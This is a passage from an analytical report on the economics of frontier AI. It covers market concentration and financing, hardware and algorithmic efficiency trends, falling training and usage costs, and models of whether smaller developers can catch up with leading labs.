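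Falling prices are better evidence of competition. OpenAI at first charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. A secure monopolist would have had less reason to cut prices so far, even if its own costs were falling. But competition won't necessarily bring in more firms. Tough price competition makes a large fixed cost harder to recover, so a market can have low prices and very few firms.

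The success of late entrants is the strongest objection to the claim that the cost of training keeps the number of developers small. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. xAI started in 2023 and had one of the five largest stocks of AI computing power by the end of 2025. But xAI spent enormous sums to get there, so its example is hardly evidence that entry is cheap. It has since joined SpaceX and become one of the companies that rent computing power to Anthropic.

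DeepSeek shows that a firm can get close to the frontier for much less. Its V3 was far better than GPT-4, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, but V3 came out 21 months later. Goldstein and Salib expect such fast followers to keep competing indefinitely, because training methods keep improving and large amounts of extra compute bring only modest gains. If they are right, more firms will reach any given level of capability, and customers will benefit. But there could still be only three firms at the frontier, where the evidence so far favours Korinek and Vipra's expectation of a concentrated market, though not of a monopoly.

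### Four possible markets

The present market structure may not last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The paper focuses mainly on who would capture the value, so the last column of the table is this report's inference.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Likely number of frontier developers |
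|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Few |
| Big AI | No | High | Few |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Several in each field |

The market of late 2026 is closest to Big AI, since capital requirements are rising and the developers with the best models earn most of the revenue. It could turn into Brent Crude AI if customers stopped noticing the difference between leading models. Margins would then shrink, and the market might support even fewer developers. A shortage of chips would slow this consolidation, because no developer can win all the customers if it lacks the capacity to serve them.

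Specialized Frontiers would change the number of firms most. Suppose the $100 billion market split into four fields of $25 billion, each with its own customers and a fixed cost of $1 billion. Each field would have room for five firms, so there could be 20 in total instead of five. This would require proprietary data to matter more than general ability. So far, general-purpose models keep getting better at specialised work, so such a split looks unlikely soon.

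### Backers, mergers and a bust

Anthropic could not have paid for its data centres from its own funds. When it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders advanced most of the money against Anthropic's promise to make lease payments for years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres.

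This backing made the loans cheaper. Investors charged 5.75 per cent on the largest protected loan, of $24 billion, and 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion without protection. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year, although the rates differ partly because the protected lenders also get their money back first. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for established developers, but a newcomer with no revenue and no supplier to back its loans would find borrowing much harder.

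Suppliers of chips and cloud services therefore strongly influence which developers can compete. They also have a reason to keep several developers in business, since each one is a customer. Google supports Anthropic even though the two compete. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed in April to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option on up to $20 billion more, and that Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon for computing capacity over a decade.

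Developers that rely on large technology companies for cloud services and investment become dependent on them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, cited by Tech Policy Press, describes how deals that trade cloud services for shares tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. Anthropic is still a separate developer and would count as a separate provider under a law like the AI Act, but it might not remain separate for long if its backers withdrew.

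Mergers have not yet reduced the number of frontier developers. SpaceX had no frontier developer of its own when it absorbed xAI, so the deal changed only xAI's owner. A merger between two of the leading developers would reduce the number, and is most likely to happen if investment collapses.

Such a collapse is easy to imagine. Anthropic's filing lists more than $895 billion of planned spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at an annual rate of $68 billion. Much of this revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts, and if they cut back, Anthropic would still owe the money.

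American railways went through something similar in the nineteenth century. Construction spending peaked at nearly 5 per cent of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI expected worldwide AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 per cent of US GDP. After the railway boom ended in the Panic of 1873, financiers bought and reorganised bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

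Wheeler (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026) warns that dominant AI firms could likewise take over weakened competitors after a crash, and wants regulators to act first. Google would be an obvious survivor because it has large profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed. A bad crash could reduce the three frontier developers to two, or even one. Google's profits offer less protection than they did, however, because investment now takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits as well.

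A crash could also make entry cheaper. Bankrupt firms would sell or rent out their chips at a discount, though chips lose value much faster than railway track. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could also remain useful after a crash. If the surviving leaders also stopped multiplying their training budgets every year, smaller developers would have time to catch up, and the number of firms near the frontier might rise even after several had failed.

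## How much cheaper a given capability becomes each year

The cost of staying at the frontier is rising, but the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability is falling, probably by a factor of about four a year. That cost depends on how many operations the training takes and how many operations a dollar buys:

cost of training = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, and better chips raise the FLOP per dollar. These gains multiply. If training takes a third as many operations after a year, and each dollar buys 1.37 times as many, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.37, or about 4.1. Researchers know the hardware figure fairly well but know much less about the algorithmic one, which causes most of the disagreement over how fast training gets cheaper.

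### Cheaper hardware

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49 per cent a year since the start of 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of the chips sold, covering 24 kinds, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell more count for more. An older Epoch AI study of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, which is 39 per cent a year.

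Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With such uneven growth, a trend fitted to three years of data depends a good deal on when the jumps occur. Comparing the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives growth of about 40 per cent a year, rather than the fitted trend's 49 per cent.

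A newcomer probably gains less than the trend suggests. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which leaves out the margin they charge renters. At that price, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average chip, but an outside customer would have to pay more. Rental prices can also rise for a while, as they did in early 2026, whatever the chips' specifications. A gain of 1.37 times a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, therefore seems reasonable for a developer without its own chips, and the examples below use it.

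### Inferring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a newer method needs to match an older method's result. One way is to rebuild the models and count the compute they use. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet, the best model of 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later, or about 1.7 times less each year.

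For language models, the usual starting point is a statistical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling relation that treats the size of the model and the amount of training data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error on unseen text and E is the floor, as before. N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants. They then added time. Suppose that better algorithms make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

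N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D in the scaling relation with these "effective" quantities. They fitted it to the published errors of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the errors of models left out of the fit. Most versions dropped E because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

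Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add together. If each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given error would halve every 8 months. Ho and colleagues found roughly the same halving time, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months means 2.8 times less compute each year, usually rounded to 3. The interval corresponds to between 5.3 and 1.8 times less compute each year.

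The interval is wide partly because compute has such a weak effect on error that a small change in the estimated exponent greatly changes the estimated rate of progress. For example, in a simple relation with compute alone and an exponent of 0.05, tripling compute cuts error above the floor by 5.3 per cent, since 3^(−0.05) = 0.947. If better algorithms achieve the same cut each year with compute held fixed, a year of progress is worth a factor of 3 in compute. The same cut would be worth a factor of 4 if the true exponent were 0.04, and a factor of 2.5 if it were 0.06.

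The method also counts any improvement that the other terms don't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't account for. Cleaner training data, for instance, counts as algorithmic progress even if nobody changed the algorithm. This hardly matters for the cost of reaching a capability, provided that a newcomer can get the same data.

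Other estimates seem to agree with a factor of about 3, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving time with a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and with a calculation of about 3 times a year from the falling prices of open models. Ho and colleagues estimated savings in pre-training, while the price calculation concerns the cost of running models. Amodei's guess may rest on private evidence or on the same published work.

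Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This includes gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out, so some of the difference is real. But the result also relies on outside estimates of training compute and on benchmark scores. A small model tuned for the benchmarks, or trained on a larger model's outputs, would make progress look faster than it was.

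### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the main challenge to a single yearly rate. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, such as an older way of telling the model where each word stands in the text. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate results would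 have given 21.7. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run, it needed 29 times as much. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale on this trend, it reaches 352 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct, counted in orders of magnitude.

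Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over eleven years, or about 2.1 times a year. They compare this with 2.8 times a year from Ho and colleagues, but Ho's total of 22,000 times over the same period is only about 2.5 times a year, so the two studies are closer than those rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill that Ho's total is about ten times too high, because compute rose over time and it is hard to separate the effects of the two statistically. That correction would lower Ho's rate to about 2.0 times a year. A rate of 3 times a year may therefore be somewhat high for pre-training up to 2023.

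The reconstruction's figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from tiny models. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also had little earlier research to draw on about scaling up LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and transformers. The finding that this gap widens with scale seems more secure than the estimate of its size in 2023.

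If they are right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rate suggests. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by today's standards, the total gain over the period might be only 20-fold. That is about 1.3-fold a year, slightly less than the gain from hardware. Developers that kept increasing their compute saw a total gain in the thousands.

For a firm that wants to reach an old frontier capability on a small budget, the problem is that its own run gets smaller as training gets cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a deliberately extreme formula that makes this easy to see. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose that

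capability = min(A, T) × T

A capability of 1,000,000 then takes 100,000 units of compute if A is 10, 10,000 units if A is 100 and 1,000 units if A is 1,000. Raising A further doesn't reduce the compute needed, because a developer with less than 1,000 units can't use all of A, and capability is then just T × T, which is less than 1,000,000. The cost then falls only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. The slowdown is surely less abrupt with real algorithms, but a capability could well get cheaper quickly for the first year or two and more slowly after that.

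The same paper offers an explanation that is more hopeful for small developers. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because their employers kept scaling up. If more of them worked at small scale, they might find methods that suit it. But there is some evidence that this won't help much soon. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small developer would have no way of knowing if an idea that looked unimpressive in a small experiment was in fact valuable.

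Rapid efficiency growth in the historical record can occur without any further savings over today's methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always 2 times as efficient as an ordinary transformer, because the series involves no new inventions. Anyone who projects gains of 3 times a year into the future is therefore assuming that new inventions will keep arriving.

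### What $100 million of training costs later

The table starts with a capability that costs $100 million to train today. It combines the hardware gain of 1.37 times a year with the central estimate of the algorithmic gain, and then with each end of Ho and colleagues' interval.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Combined gain a year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
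| 1.8 times | 2.5 times | $41 million | $16 million | $6.7 million |
| 3 times | 4.1 times | $24 million | $5.9 million | $1.4 million |
| 5.3 times | 7.3 times | $14 million | $1.9 million | $0.26 million |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 3 after one year and by a factor of about 25 after three. The three-year gap is enough to separate a cost that many companies could pay from one that a single university department could pay. The hardware figure matters much less. Using Epoch AI's 1.49 instead of 1.37 lowers the central estimate after three years from $1.4 million to $1.1 million.

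MIRI's rates give odd results over the same period. If algorithmic efficiency improved 60-fold each year, the $100 million capability would cost about $180 after three years. Even with a 16-fold yearly improvement, it would cost about $9,500. Such rates might hold briefly, for example while developers were working out how to do reinforcement learning, but it isn't reasonable to extrapolate them over three years.

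DeepSeek's V3 provides a rough check on the table. It cost about a twentieth as much to train as GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, a fall of about 5.5 times a year, which is between the central and high rows. V3 was also the better model, so the cost of merely matching GPT-4 had fallen further. But the two figures may not cover the same expenses, and DeepSeek is one of the most efficient developers, so an average firm would have spent more. The central row's rate therefore looks somewhat low for the best followers, though it may be about right for others.

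Although a given capability gets cheaper each year, the cost of the largest training runs is rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This is because developers have increased training compute about fivefold each year, far faster than chips have improved.

### What the cost of the final run leaves out

A cost of $1.4 million for a once-expensive capability covers only the final training run. Epoch AI calculates such costs by spreading the price of the computing cluster over its useful life and counting only the time the run takes. About half the cost is for the main chips, and the rest is for other hardware and energy. A cluster that cost $1.6 billion and lasted four years would lose about $100 million of its value during a three-month run. The developer would still have to raise the full $1.6 billion or find someone willing to rent it the cluster for just three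 months.

The calculation also leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries, which probably get cheaper more slowly than the run itself. Suppose the $100 million run needed another $200 million of this other work, which gets cheaper only as fast as hardware does. After three years the run costs $1.4 million, but the other work still costs $78 million. The total has fallen from $300 million to $79 million, a factor of less than 4, while the cost of the run alone has fallen by a factor of about 70. Salaries don't follow the price of hardware, so the true total might fall even less. A follower that copies published methods avoids much of this expense.

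Reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder to allow for. Ho and colleagues excluded it, and Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, before it became a large expense. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it as a single model, which is sensible for counting but hides the extra training. Nobody has published a long series showing how much less reinforcement learning it takes each year to reach a fixed level of capability. MIRI's figures suggest that post-training has improved quickly. But if reinforcement learning makes up half of a model's cost, as it may for Reflection's Beam, and that half is not falling at the usual rate, the table's error grows each year.

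### The price of use

The price of using a model, which people often confuse with the cost of training one, has fallen faster on some measures. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) finds that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of very hard science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the same company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of a capability falls by a factor of about 75 a year when the capability is new, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the price falls fastest at first because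 the first firm to offer a capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking profit margin and not from a lower cost of computation.

Earlier estimates varied even more. Epoch AI had found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual fall for advanced benchmarks and attributes it to competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

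Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, using a price index built from 21,024 list prices and adjusted for capability, much as statistical agencies adjust computer prices for speed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7 rather than 13. The price did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

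The two results mostly measure different things. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to get a particular score, so one very cheap new model can lower the price immediately. Zhu estimates how list prices relate to capability across models, including those nobody would choose on cost alone. Zhu also measures the price per token, whereas Roodman measures the price per question, which falls further if a model needs fewer tokens to answer. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test Roodman's figure.

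Benchmarks are a weak point for both. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the models' ranking barely changed, but under two of three statistical methods the estimated price decline shrank by 0.4 to 0.5 a year on a logarithmic scale, almost as much as the main estimate of 0.51. Roodman's figure is probably the more useful one for a buyer who wants the cheapest model that passes a particular test, but AI in general did not necessarily become 13 times cheaper in a year.

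Neither price can stand in for the cost of training when estimating the number of developers. A customer can use a cheap model without training one, and a developer may spend more on training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. The capacity to run models can also grow faster than raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because running a model depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips.

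Reinforcement learning can lower the cost of training a model to a given capability while raising the cost of running it. It teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering, so the developer needs less pre-training but more computation for every answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of this extra computation. A newcomer may therefore be able to reach an old frontier capability cheaply but still be unable to serve it to many customers at a competitive price.

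## Whether cheaper training lets followers catch up with the leaders

Cheaper training lets followers reach levels of capability that the leaders reached earlier, but it does not by itself let them catch up, because the leaders can use the same chips and algorithms to train stronger models. Whether the gap shrinks depends partly on how one measures it. A follower with a fixed budget falls more and more years behind a leader whose budget keeps growing, but the follower's prediction error may eventually come close to the leader's. The evidence from 2026 suggests that prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a worse one to what customers will pay for it, so the leaders' advantage will probably last as long as extra capability is worth a lot of money.

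### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into b operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Here f_h is hardware price-performance, f_a is algorithmic efficiency and f_c, which combines them, is compute efficiency. Since f_h and f_a both improve over time, the same investment buys more performance each year. Performance is a technical measure, such as error on unseen text, and improves smoothly. Capabilities are what a model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems, and can appear quite suddenly once performance passes some level.

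As computing gets more efficient, developers can reach the same performance with less investment (the access effect) and better performance with the same investment (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better classifier.

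In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz model three kinds of actor: large investors who want to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and individuals or academic groups with very little compute. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the secondary actor and finally the individual. But by the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor has kept improving and has already reached a second capability, Y.

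This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that each actor's investment stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. The curves are also conceptual, with no measured slopes. The model therefore predicts the order in which actors reach a capability, but not how long each has to wait or how large the leader's advantage is.

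### A leader with ten times the budget

Adding numbers gives an idea of the delay. Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million, and that compute efficiency grows 4.1 times a year for both, the central estimate from the previous section. After one year, the follower's $100 million does the work of $410 million at the start. It does the work of $1 billion when

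4.1^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 4.1 = 1.6 years

The follower then has a model as good as the leader's first one. But by then the leader can spend $1 billion to train a model that would originally have cost $10 billion, so the follower stays 1.6 years behind as long as both budgets are fixed.

In practice, leaders have raised their training budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the leader's budget triples every year, its effective compute (its budget multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grows by a factor of 3 × 4.1 = 12.3 a year. The follower needs an extra ln 3 / ln 4.1 = 0.8 years to make up for each tripling. It matches the leader's first model 1.6 years after the leader trains it, but the lag grows to 2.4 years for the model trained a year later and 3.2 years for the one after that.

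The lag on a given date grows more slowly, by about 0.44 years a year, because the follower is always matching an older model. Five years after the start, the follower can do what the leader could do after 1.9 years, so it is 3.1 years behind.

The table shows that a follower does far better if it can also raise its budget. In all three rows, the leader's budget triples every year and reaches $27 billion after three years.

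| Follower's budget | Follower's spending after three years | Time needed to match the leader's first model | Time needed to match the leader's model from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $100 million | $100 million | 1.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Doubles every year | $800 million | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Triples every year | $2.7 billion | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |

In the last row, the follower never has more than a tenth of the leader's budget, yet it is less than a year behind. This is because everyone's effective compute grows 12.3 times a year, so growing tenfold takes only 11 months. Fast growth at the frontier makes keeping up expensive, but a developer that does keep up is never far behind in time.

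The actual followers look more like the last row than the first. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only four months behind in July 2026. Some are closer than the calculation predicts. DeepSeek's V4 used an estimated fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. At 12.3 times a year, that should put it about 19 months behind, but an updated version was only six months behind the frontier in August. The estimate for Grok 4 could be badly wrong, or DeepSeek's methods could be better than average. DeepSeek may also have learned from other developers' models, which the calculation does not allow for.

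### What could shrink or widen the lead

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. The ceiling may be technical, because a model can't learn more than its training data contain, or it may be practical. For example, classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and understanding rarer words wouldn't improve a device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands. The leader then has little left to gain, while the access effect still helps everyone else. Rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar result even without a ceiling.

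But leaders may keep their best algorithms secret or design their own chips, which would make it harder for followers to catch up. If the follower's efficiency tripled each year while the leader's grew 4.1-fold, the follower would need 2.1 years instead of 1.6 to match the leader's first model, and the wait would grow by about 0.3 years for each later model, even with both budgets fixed. Algorithms that work best at large scale, which seem to account for much of past progress, would also slow followers down.

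A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into office software that people already use. In direct competition, even a tiny advantage can matter a great deal. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals gets the profitable trades, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the other side's. In these fields, followers may not benefit much if absolute performance reaches a ceiling.

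Because there are many factors on each side, Heim and Pilz conclude that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve. Their model can't support a firmer conclusion because it doesn't determine the shape of the curve.

### The meek-models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion for followers in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They assume a specific relationship between compute and performance, and argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that "meek" models will approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. Meek models are those trained on a small, fixed budget.

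The argument starts from the scaling relation, with the floor written as L₀:

L = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

Gundlach and colleagues take A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7 from earlier research. C is now effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms. Both developers start with a budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92 times a year. The leader also increases its investment 3.57 times a year, for a total of about 14 times. When one subtracts the leader's loss from the meek developer's, the floor cancels out:

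gap = A·(3.92^t·C₀)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C₀)^(−α)

The starting error above the floor, A·C₀^(−α), works out at 0.85. Multiplying compute by 3.92 cuts this error to 81 per cent of its previous level, and multiplying it by 14 cuts it to 66 per cent. The formula therefore simplifies to

gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

At first the leader's error falls faster and the gap opens. Later the leader has almost no error left to remove, while the meek developer is still improving, so the gap closes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when the gap is widest:

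t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α·ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The following values come from the same formula and parameters.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's error above the floor | Leader's error above the floor | Gap | Meek error ÷ leader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
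| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

After ten years the leader is spending 336,000 times as much as the meek developer, and its loss is 0.09 lower, less than half the gap in year 3.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak instead of three. A $1,000 training run was at the frontier in about 2017, so the peak could have come around 2020 or could still be ahead. The gap eventually closes for any positive α, because both errors shrink towards zero.

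This mathematics is consistent with the leader-and-follower example. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the follower's budget and triples it every year, while the follower's budget stays fixed. If α is 0.155, the gap in error peaks after about 1.3 years and then shrinks, even though the follower's lag in years keeps growing. The dispute is over which of these two measures matters.

Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap in error is the right one to measure. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that the gap in scores also opens and then closes. But no model in their data scored above 80 per cent, so the fitted curve levels off there, and any two models on the flat part look equal. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two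 models predicts it better. The answer is about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, so the observer needs more text as the models converge. But even a gap of 0.01 would require only 265 tokens, less than a page.

Gundlach and colleagues compared actual models and call the data inconclusive. Among models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best one had been closing in on the best model at any price. Among models with a similar number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The second comparison is more relevant to counting developers.

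### Small errors and long tasks

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the argument. Although the difference between the two errors shrinks, their ratio keeps growing, and after 15 years the meek developer has 19 times as much avoidable error as the leader. This hardly matters for a short task, but it can determine whether the model succeeds at a long one.

All three authors of *Meek Models* took up this problem in a follow-up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model fails each step with probability ε, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. The longest task that the model completes half the time is then

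n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. For a model that gets 99.9 per cent right, the figure is about 693 steps. The two differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, yet one can do jobs ten times as long. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the relation won't be this strict, but a small difference in error rate can still mean a large difference in usefulness.

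Fogelson and colleagues prove that whether a developer with slower exponential growth in compute catches up with a faster one depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the slower developer eventually catches up. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The proof requires the measure to behave smoothly at large scale. A measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly does, grows too fast for the gap to close. On such an index, a leader that multiplies its investment every year pulls further ahead by the same number of points each year.

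Their illustration uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and that a meek developer follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed, starting from GPT-4. Their formulas give the following picture five years after GPT-4's release:

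| Measure | Frontier model | Meek model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four-minute tasks | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 87% | 41% |
| Time horizon | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |

These numbers are stylised, not forecasts, but they show that the same two models can look nearly equal on some tasks and far apart on others. A customer who wants short emails would have little reason to pay for the frontier model, while the meek model would be of little use for a week of unsupervised programming.

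In computer chess, whether followers have caught up with the leaders depends on the goal. A cheap phone can now beat the human world champion, so its computing power is enough for anyone who only wants to beat humans. In matches between programs, extra computing power can still be an advantage.

### Loss and capability in 2026

Until recently, outsiders could not compare the loss of leading models with what those models could do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures for the first time. It reports the loss after pre-training for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

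These losses span a small range. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99, and reports that models began resolving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The difference is 0.23, close to the largest gap in the meek-models table. The comparison is rough, because the two calculations use different kinds of text and much of the models' mathematical ability came from later training. Still, a gap of about 0.2 clearly does not guarantee that two models are similar in practice.

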